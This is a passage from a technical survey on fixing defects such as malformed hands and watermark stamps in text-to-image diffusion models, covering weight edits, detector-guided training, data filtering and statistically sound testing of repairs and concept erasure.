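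LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd because the edit didn't suit the model's text encoder, even though LocoGen had found layers that controlled the attribute. In a CLIP encoder, each word's vector can draw only on the words before it, so the vector for the last word of a name sums up the whole name. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder uses context from both directions, which spreads the name over the vectors of later words too, and LocoEdit changes only one of them.

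They also switched off individual neurons in the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons removed an artist's style, but the pictures got worse as more were switched off, presumably because the same neurons serve other purposes.

In a diffusion transformer, the text vectors change with the picture and the layer, so no single $k$ represents "Van Gogh" inside the denoiser. A developer could still edit the text encoder, or collect the vectors from many pictures and denoising steps and use them all in the formula.

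### A defect that no word names

All of these edits replaced something a prompt can name with something the model could already draw. The same kind of edit suits a watermark that appears only with the words "press photo", because the developer can map "press photo" to "photo" and then check whether the watermark still appears with "news agency picture".

Editing a word's vector is a poor fit for a defect like a malformed hand. When the prompt is for a violinist, the vector for "violinist" is the same whether the fingers come out fused or not. If 12% of the pictures have a malformed hand, an edit to that vector also changes the other 88%. There is also no obvious target $v$, because no wording, including "a hand with five fingers", reliably produces a good hand.

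The developer could look for the target $v$ by experiment. Zarei and colleagues adjusted text vectors until the denoiser's error on good pictures fell, and the developer could do the same with pictures of well-drawn hands and use the result as $v$. The developer could instead edit a matrix inside the denoiser, taking $k$ from the denoiser's activity when fingers are about to fuse. This requires a pattern of activity that occurs with bad hands but not with good ones, and tracing methods have not yet found one.

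### Training on marked defects

DiffDoctor needs a detector that can mark the defect, but it doesn't need a word for it. Wang and colleagues built the detector first because the existing ones were unsuitable for training. About 25,000 pictures with marked defects were already available, but most came from weaker generators that nearly always drew bad hands, so a detector trained on them also marked good hands as defective.

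The researchers first added real photographs, which need no labels because they contain no generation defects. They then looked for kinds of picture on which the detector was suspiciously confident or unconfident, and had a language model write prompts for more of them. Better generators turned these prompts into both good and bad pictures, and people labelled 2,000 of the hardest. The detector labelled the rest over several rounds, until the training set exceeded 1 million examples, so most of the labels are its own predictions.

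On a test set of 771 difficult pictures and real photographs, the detector's mean squared error fell from 1.60% to 1.17% with the added photographs, 0.50% with the hard cases and 0.34% with the automatic labels. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The automatic labels made the detector slightly more likely to miss defects.

To train the generator, Wang and colleagues had it draw pictures from 3,000 prompts about people, animals and lettering. The detector produced a defect map $C$ for each picture $x$, and the loss was the average confidence over the suspicious pixels:

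$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, C(x)_{ij} .$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is 1 where the confidence exceeds 0.1 and 0 elsewhere, and $N$ is the number of pixels where $M_{ij}$ is 1. The detector is a neural network, so one can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change this loss, and adjust the weights to lower it. To save memory, the researchers followed the calculation back through only the last quarter of the denoising steps. They trained LoRA layers and kept the original weights fixed.

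The defect map thus selects the pixels to improve, while the gradient determines which weights change. Nobody has to know which component draws hands.

The table shows the results on 100 new prompts. A picture counts as defective if the detector's confidence exceeds 0.5 anywhere in it. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to maximise HPSv2, a score for whole pictures that predicts human preferences. The last two columns show how often 24 people chose a picture made after DiffDoctor's training over one made before it, first for having fewer defects and then for general quality.

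| Model | Defective before | After DiffDoctor | After training on HPSv2 | Chosen for fewer defects | Chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 82.7% | 22.0% | 80.7% | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| SDXL | 55.3% | 27.5% | 81.2% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Kolors | 65.3% | 29.3% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 50.8% |

The counts of defective pictures seem to come from the same detector that supplied the training signal, so they may overstate the improvement. The human choices are a better guide. If people always preferred a picture without defects to one with them and otherwise chose at random, the shares in the table would correspond to drops in the defect rate of about 27 percentage points for FLUX.1[schnell], 36 for SDXL and 22 for Kolors. The detector's counts give drops of 61, 28 and 36 points. The two estimates roughly agree for SDXL, but for FLUX.1[schnell] the human choices imply less than half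 the improvement that the detector's counts do.

This is still good evidence that the training reduces defects. Raters judged general quality to be about the same, and the layout of the pictures hardly changed. A LoRA add-on made specifically for hands lowered FLUX.1[schnell]'s count only to 60.5%, which is unsurprising because the count covers every kind of defect.

### Whether the marking matters

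Training on HPSv2 barely helped on two models and made SDXL much worse by the detector's count. But HPSv2 differs from DiffDoctor's signal both in rating the whole picture and in not being designed to detect defects, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

One of DiffDoctor's ablations comes closer to testing how much the map adds to a plain score for defects. In one version, the loss used only the most suspicious pixel, which makes it nearly a score for the whole picture. The model trained this way had an ImageReward of 1.16, compared with 1.18 when the loss used every suspicious pixel, a difference within the spread of repeated measurements. Wang and colleagues did not compare defect rates in this ablation because every version had lowered the detector's confidence. We therefore still don't know how much the map adds.

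Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that general scores are poor at detecting defects. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound and one defective picture for the same prompt, and checked which picture each score rated higher, counting ties as half.

| Score | What it rates | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
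|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Image quality | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 0.42 |
| DeQA | Image quality | 0.51 |
| HPS | Human preference | 0.53 |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of the requested objects | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | Defects | 0.80 |

The last row is their own score, the probability that a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic defects. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. Park and colleagues found the same model no better than chance at judging single pictures, but comparing two pictures is easier, and the refined question probably helped too.

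Hong and colleagues then trained Janus-Pro, a model that draws pictures piece by piece, with several of these scores as the reward. Training on each score raised that score, but bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies persisted in every case. Adding ArtifactReward always raised GPT-4o's rating of realism, for example from 0.45 to 0.58 when combined with HPS. So a whole-picture reward can help if it responds to defects. The researchers report fewer visible defects but did not count them.

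### Region-level methods since DiffDoctor

Several later methods use reinforcement learning, in particular Flow-GRPO, which generates a group of pictures for one prompt, scores them, and makes the denoising steps behind the better ones more likely. When each picture gets only one score, training reinforces a fused hand in an otherwise excellent picture as much as the rest of the picture.

*ImageDoctor* (2025) adds a defect map to this procedure and reports better results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium than with its whole-picture score. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, its public code only multiplies each position's contribution by one minus the confidence that a defect is there. The marked regions therefore count for less in training, whether the picture scores well or badly.

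Zhang and colleagues' own method, BoxFlow-GRPO, gives each position its own reward. It starts from a general score $R$ for the whole picture and subtracts a penalty wherever a box covers position $(h,w)$:

$$R_D(h,w) = R - \alpha_{\text{vis}}W_{\text{vis}}(h,w) - \alpha_{\text{mis}}W_{\text{mis}}(h,w) .$$

$W_{\text{vis}}$ and $W_{\text{mis}}$ are the severities of the visible flaws and the mismatches at that position, and the two $\alpha$ values set the strength of the penalties. The method then compares this reward with the average at the same position across eight pictures for the prompt. The pictures may have different layouts, so the method can compare a hand in one with a door in another.

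After 500 training steps on FLUX.1-dev, BoxFlow-GRPO had slightly improved all five automatic measures. The clearest effect was on realism, measured as the probability a separate classifier assigns to a picture being a real photograph, which rose from 0.211 to 0.228. Training with the same general score but without boxes lowered it to 0.149, as the pictures drifted towards illustration. ImageDoctor gave 0.201 with its whole-picture score alone and 0.199 with its map added, so the map made almost no difference to realism.

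The researchers tried three settings for the penalties and kept the only one that improved all five measures, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. They also don't report how often defects occurred before and after training. Their boxes may be too imprecise to help much, since even people agree poorly on where defects are.

*SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) calculates how sensitive the reward is to each part of the picture and concentrates training on the most sensitive parts, so nobody has to mark the defects. The method should work well for objects named in the prompt. It may do little for fingers, because a reward that barely changes when a hand is malformed will probably not be sensitive to that hand's pixels.

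Preference training uses pairs of pictures, one better and one worse. If two pictures of the violinist differ in her face, her coat and the light as well as her fingers, the pair doesn't show which difference made one better. In *Di3PO*, Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026) construct pairs that differ in the target region while the surroundings stay stable. They tested this on lettering and report improvements over ordinary preference training and over fine-tuning on good examples. ArtiAgent's pairs of clean and damaged photographs have a similar form, so a developer might be able to use them in the same way for hands.

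### Satisfying the detector without removing the defect

A model trained against a defect detector learns to lower the detector's confidence that an image contains a defect. It can do this by drawing better hands, but it might also draw hands that are blurred, very small or hidden behind an object such as a violin. It could even keep drawing fused fingers in a form that the detector misses.

Suppose that 12% of pictures have a malformed hand and the detector catches 70% of them. Ignoring false alarms, the measured defect rate is 8.4%. If training leaves the true rate at 12% but shifts the defects towards forms that the detector catches only 20% of the time, the measured rate falls to 2.4%, even though users see malformed hands as often as before.

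Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained FLUX.1[schnell] with a detector built only from the older annotations. The detector's confidence fluctuated, then dropped sharply, and the pictures became blurred. ImageReward fell from 1.18 to about −0.9. They suggest that the detector had penalised nearly every picture, including those with good hands, so blurring everything was the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

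A good detector delays the decline in image quality but does not prevent it. With the best detector tested, three rounds of training gave good pictures, but after ten rounds the pictures had unnaturally smooth patterns and ImageReward had dropped to 0.90. Mixing in the ordinary denoising objective on real photographs kept ImageReward at 1.18 after ten rounds, but caused larger changes in layout. Stopping early also works if the developer monitors something other than the detector's confidence.

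Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, restrict what the model can change. They draw a picture $\hat I_0$ with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, mark its bad regions with a mask $\mathcal{M}$, and draw $\hat I$ from the same noise with the model in training. The training maximises

$$r(\hat I, c) - \beta\,\big\lVert (1 - \mathcal{M}(\hat I_0)) \odot (\hat I_0 - \hat I) \big\rVert ,$$

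where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the prompt and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalises any change outside the mask, with a strength set by $\beta$. Without it, the model could raise its reward by drawing an entirely different picture, as it did in their example of a stop sign. The finished model needs no mask to draw.

This makes it harder to remove the violinist or turn her into a cartoon, but the model can still blur her fingers, which lie inside the mask. The restriction may also hinder repairs that need to change unmarked pixels, such as adding a missing arm. Xing and colleagues widen their masks a little, which allows small changes around the defect. They report that the method improves the target quality with little or no harm to other qualities, and that it works for both visible defects and unwanted sexual or violent content.

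The training method probably matters too. DiffDoctor and Focus-N-Fix follow the gradient of the detector or reward directly, so they can find small pixel changes that lower its confidence. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning is less vulnerable to this because it uses only the scores. But reinforcement learning could also exploit the rewards in their own experiments, so it is at most a partial defence.

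### Changing the training data

A developer who controls the training data can remove the pictures that teach a defect, describe them better, or add what is missing.

Filtering requires a detector that can find the defect in training pictures. Suppose that 1% of 3 billion training pictures carry a stamp, and a detector finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Filtering removes 27 million stamped pictures and nearly 30 million unstamped ones, and leaves 3 million stamped pictures. Their share of the collection falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the model drew stamps as often as they occurred in its training data, the defect rate would also fall about tenfold. It might fall less, because similar stamps repeated a few million times are easy to learn.

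Recaptioning uses the same detector but keeps the stamped pictures. If the captions mention the stamp wherever the detector finds one, then, as after filtering, only about 0.1% of the pictures whose captions don't mention a stamp will have one. Ordinary prompts should then produce as few stamps as after filtering, while the model still learns from everything else in the stamped pictures. MOSI.AI's watermark captions are an example of this method. However, the model can still draw the stamp, and a rewritten prompt might mention it by accident.

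Correcting the captions did improve counting in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, but that result doesn't tell us what recaptioning would do for hands.

For the violinist's fingers, there may be nothing to remove or rename. Filtering out pictures made by other generators, as MOSI.AI does, would at least keep the model from learning the malformed hands in them. Otherwise, the developer can add photographs of people holding instruments, which should help if such photographs are rare in the training data. But the extra fingers drawn by Aithal and colleagues' small model suggest that good examples may not be enough.

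Retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove the influence of bad pictures, but it takes by far the most computation. Continuing to train the existing model on the corrected data takes much less. However, training then starts from weights learned on the old data, so the model may still reproduce a stamp that no longer appears in the training pictures.

### Choosing a route

The table compares the three routes for a developer who already knows what the defect is.

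| | Closed-form edit | Training on marked defects | Changing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under a second per edit, plus the search for the component | A detector and a further round of training | From a short fine-tuning to full retraining |
| Access | Weights | Weights and a detector | Weights for fine-tuning, the whole training set for filtering |
| Reach | Things a prompt can name | Defects that a detector can mark | Defects caused by bad, mislabelled or missing pictures |
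| Permanence | Lost when the developer trains a new model | Lost when the developer trains a new model | Carries over if the new model uses the same data |

In the second route, most of the effort goes into the detector. Zhang and colleagues' annotators spent about 1,085 hours marking defects, while training FLUX.1-dev took only 500 steps on eight GPUs. A developer can reuse a detector on other models, as Wang and colleagues did with three, but detectors tend to do worse on newer generators.

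Publishing the weights also makes a repair less permanent. Basu and colleagues note that someone with the weights can fine-tune the text encoder on Van Gogh's paintings to bring his style back. If the developer distributes the repair as separate LoRA layers, users can leave them out. This hardly matters for malformed hands, because users have no reason to undo the repair, but it does matter for a picture that the developer has agreed to delete.

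The stamp and the fused fingers therefore need different repairs. If the stamp is tied to one phrase, it makes sense to try a closed-form edit first because it is so quick. If the stamp appears with all kinds of prompts, the training data needs filtering or recaptioning before the next version, and training against a watermark detector can help in the meantime. For the fingers, training on marked defects has the most direct evidence, and it doesn't require knowing which layer fuses them or which photographs are missing from the training data.

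## Checking that a repair worked and did no other harm

Suppose the developer has trained the model against a hand detector, and the detector now flags far fewer pictures of the violinist. The model may now draw better hands, or training may only have tuned it to this prompt or this detector. To find out, the developer has to compare the original and repaired models on tests the repair didn't use. The table sets out a test plan for the fused fingers and for a stamp that appears with the words "press photo".

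| Test | Fused fingers | Stamp | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, new seeds | The violinist in the red coat | "Press photo of a violinist" | A repair that works only on the seeds used to develop it |
| Paraphrases | "A fiddler in a scarlet coat" | "News agency picture of a violinist" | A repair tied to particular words |
| Related prompts that should improve | People holding umbrellas or cups | Press photos of football matches | A repair tied to one subject |
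| Prompts that should not change | Landscapes, animals, empty rooms | Shop signs, book covers | Damage elsewhere |
| A separate judge | People, or a detector trained on other labels | People, or another watermark detector | A model that has learned to satisfy the first detector |

The paraphrases should resemble what users type. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), Moon, Lee and colleagues object that researchers often test an edit with a single prompt, such as "a photo of" followed by the subject's name. Their test has 16,000 prompts for each of 33 subjects, including translations into five languages. It also checks whether everything else in the prompt still appears. For example, a repair that removes the stamp from press photos should leave the violinist in them.

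### How many pictures to make

To compare a defect rate $p_1$ before the repair with a rate $p_2$ after it, the number of pictures needed from each model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} ,$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an invented fall from 12% to 4%, this gives $7.84 \times 0.144 / 0.0064 \approx 176$. A slightly more careful formula gives 179, so about 180 pictures per model are enough.

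This assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. With a detector that catches 70% of defects and wrongly flags 10% of pictures without defects, the measured defect rate would fall from 17.2% to 12.4%, and the developer would need about 860 pictures per model, or about 1,720 in total, to confirm the fall. Having people inspect 360 pictures may be easier than generating that many.

Side effects are harder to rule out because they may be rare. If a new fault occurred in 1% of pictures, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so 300 clean pictures are still compatible with a rate of about 1%. Detecting that a repair had doubled the rate of an existing fault from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 pictures per model.

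For prompts that should not change, testing many prompts with few seeds is better than testing few prompts with many seeds. Suppose the repair ruins every picture for 2% of prompts. With 30 prompts and ten seeds each, the developer has a 55% chance of choosing no affected prompt. With 300 prompts and one seed each, the chance is about 0.2%.

### When to reuse seeds

The test seeds should not have been used in making the repair, but the developer can run the same seeds through both the original and repaired models. This reduces the number of seeds needed if the repair leaves most of each picture unchanged. If the repaired model fails only on seeds that also failed before, about 100 seeds are enough to show the fall in failure rate from 12% to 4%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the developer still needs about 180.

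The changed denoiser produces a slightly different latent at the first step, and the differences can grow until the same seed gives a different violinist in a different pose. If a landscape prompt gives nearly the same image before and after the repair, that is good evidence that the repair didn't affect it, but a different image isn't evidence of harm.

*I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) compared pictures from before and after an edit, but in two of its three tests a programming mistake gave the two pictures different seeds. This made the measurements noisier, especially those that compare pixels directly.

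### Damage to other subjects

Most measurements of side effects come from concept erasure, in which researchers change a model so that it stops drawing a named thing, such as cats or Van Gogh's style. Erasing a whole concept is a harsher change than improving how a model draws hands, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how much damage a repair will do.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with more than ten prompts per subject and ten seeds per prompt. UCE is a closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights, and the other methods involve further training. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested subject. The first three columns are averages over ten erased objects, and the last is from a separate test of erasing artists' styles.

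| Method | Erased object, by name | Erased object, by synonym | Similar objects | Similar artists' styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |

UCE seems to have barely harmed similar objects, though it also erased the least. But a badly drawn tiger can still be recognisable. Amara and colleagues also used a model trained on human ratings to score how free pictures were from defects. After they erased "cat", the score for related subjects fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, about as far as with MACE and AdvUnlearn. Some of the animals had misaligned body parts. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of pictures also judged the original model's pictures to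 have fewer distortions.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found much more damage. Their 5,056 prompts combine 79 kinds of object with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". They made four pictures per prompt before and after each erasure, using the same seeds. For prompts that should have been unaffected, the share of pictures showing the right thing fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method.

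UCE again did the least harm, but its accuracy fell by about 25 points here, compared with only 2 for similar objects in Amara and colleagues' test. The more complicated prompts may explain some of the gap. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) argue that such differences in test conditions make published results hard to compare. They offer software that runs 12 methods through the same tests.

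Saha and colleagues also found that erasing one object can cause its attributes to appear on another. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that could no longer draw the bench sometimes drew a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the share of pictures with the attribute on the other object rose from about 35% to between 52% and 62%.

It is hard to predict which subjects an edit will damage. Benitez Pereira and colleagues made 900 edited models, each with one person, dog breed or kind of scene erased, and used each model to generate images of all 100 members of its group. None of their four measures of similarity reliably predicted the damage. Prediction worked best for one method on scenes, where the most similar scene was among the five most damaged for 56 of the 100 erasures, compared with about 5 by chance. Testing only the most similar subjects would therefore miss much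 of the harm.

The damage also depends on which subjects the developer protects during the edit. When the researchers erased "football field", the CLIP score for indoor basketball courts fell by 0.1 if they protected only other sports venues, but by 15.5 if they protected only scenes unrelated to sport. If the developer tests the same subjects that the edit protected, the repair will look safer than it is.

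A repaired model can also lose variety. According to *TILDE* (2026), methods that simply maximise a score for forgetting can push the model towards a narrow set of pictures. The developer has to compare pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds and see whether they have become more alike, because checking each picture separately won't reveal the loss.

### Return under new wording or after further training

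The second and third columns of the table show why the plan should include paraphrases. With every method, the erased object appeared more often when the prompt used a synonym. Erasing a broader name is even less effective. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles, such as cars and bicycles, still produced them at least 91% of the time. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that erasing a subject through varied prompts works better than using a single keyword.

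Rewording a prompt can also hide a side effect. One edit by Benitez Pereira and colleagues replaced football fields with the moon, and the moon also appeared in pictures of basketball courts. But prompts for a crowded court produced ordinary sports venues.

Further training can undo an erasure even if the new pictures don't show what was erased. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. With ESD, a face-recognition model identified the erased people in 14% of pictures before this training and 95% afterwards. With MACE, the share rose from 4% to 39%, but with UCE it stayed below 1%.

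They explain the return of erased content with a simplified linear model. In this model, some of the content comes back if the weight changes from the new training overlap at all with the directions that the erasure suppressed. They have not shown that the same holds for a full denoiser, and the linear model doesn't explain why UCE was so stable. They suspect that UCE's direct edit of the cross-attention weights is harder to disturb.

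UCE did much worse when researchers trained the edited model on the erased content itself. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), a short round of training on pictures in Van Gogh's style restored the style in most pictures from models edited with UCE and several other methods. AdvUnlearn held up better, with its erasure rate falling from 92% to 72.5%. The rate for CeFlune, the study's own method, fell from 99% to 0%, and the researchers suggest that being able to restore a style could be useful. A developer who keeps updating a repaired model should therefore repeat the tests after every update.

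### Why an average score can miss a hand

Developers often check for side effects with FID. As *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains, a network trained to recognise objects turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of these lists for real pictures ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

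$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big) .$$

Each of the 2,048 numbers is an average over an 8 by 8 grid of positions. Suppose that repairing a hand changes one of the 64 cells, and that the fall from 12% to 4% means that 8% of pictures change. The mean across pictures then moves by $0.08/64$, or 1/800 of the change in that cell. If the developer uses FID to compare the two models' pictures directly, the first term squares this shift, giving 1/640,000 of the squared change in the cell. A real hand would affect several cells, but the effect would still be tiny.

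A variant called sFID uses features that keep their positions, according to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), but like FID it describes a whole collection of pictures. The recognition network is also poorly suited to assessing hands, because ImageNet, the collection it learned from, has no category for the human hand. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) points out that FID is closely tied to ImageNet's categories.

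FID can also react strongly to changes that hardly matter. *Wuerstchen* (2023) found that mild JPEG compression alone gave real photographs an FID in the same range as its image generators. A small rise in FID after a repair may therefore not indicate visible harm.

Region-level measures avoid this averaging. The developer can crop every hand at full resolution, mix the crops from both models, and have several people count the malformed ones without knowing which model produced them. Counting is more informative than asking people which picture they prefer, because a preference may depend on the lighting or the face. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient models, begins its visual inspection of generated faces with the ears, eyes, neck and hair, where faults are often easiest to see. Defect maps can direct people to less obvious places. When Amara and colleagues erased "goldfish"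 and asked for a guppy, the maps showed defects in different parts of the picture depending on the erasure method.

The developer should also measure what share of pictures show a hand. If that share falls from 90% to 60%, the defect rate across all pictures falls from 12% to 8% even though the hands are no better. The people judging the crops should also see the whole pictures, since the repair may have improved the hand but distorted the arm.

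### Hidden, reduced or removed

A repair has only hidden a defect if the original prompts no longer produce it but other inputs still do. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the erased content in less than 5% of pictures for every method. When the researchers searched for inputs that might bring it back, the share rose to 71% for UCE but stayed at 0.6% for gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to do worse on the erased content.

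More thorough erasure did more harm to unrelated subjects. The classifier recognised these in 75% of pictures from UCE but only 52% of those from gradient ascent. One test was also not enough to show that the content had been removed. With STEREO, another method, the search for inputs brought the content back in only 6% of pictures, but it returned in up to 21% when the edited model had to finish pictures that the original model had begun.

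A developer should claim that a repair reduced a defect only if the defect rate is lower on new seeds, paraphrases and related prompts, as measured by a judge that wasn't used in the repair. The confidence interval for the difference should exclude zero. For a defect in hands, hands should also be visible as often as before. The developer should report the remaining defect rate and any side effects.

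Calling a defect removed requires much more evidence, because no number of clean pictures can show that its rate is zero. The developer can set a maximum acceptable rate in advance and show that the upper end of the interval for the defect's rate is below it for every kind of wording tested. The defect should also not reappear after further training or when several different methods are used to search for inputs that trigger it. Those searches should also be run on content the model never learned, as a control, as in the DoRI test of memorised images.

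After a repair that stops a model from giving a violinist fused fingers, the model may still be able to draw fused fingers for someone who asks for them, and that is no reason to reject the repair. If the repair is meant to remove a photograph that the developer has agreed to delete, the model should be unable to reproduce it even on request.
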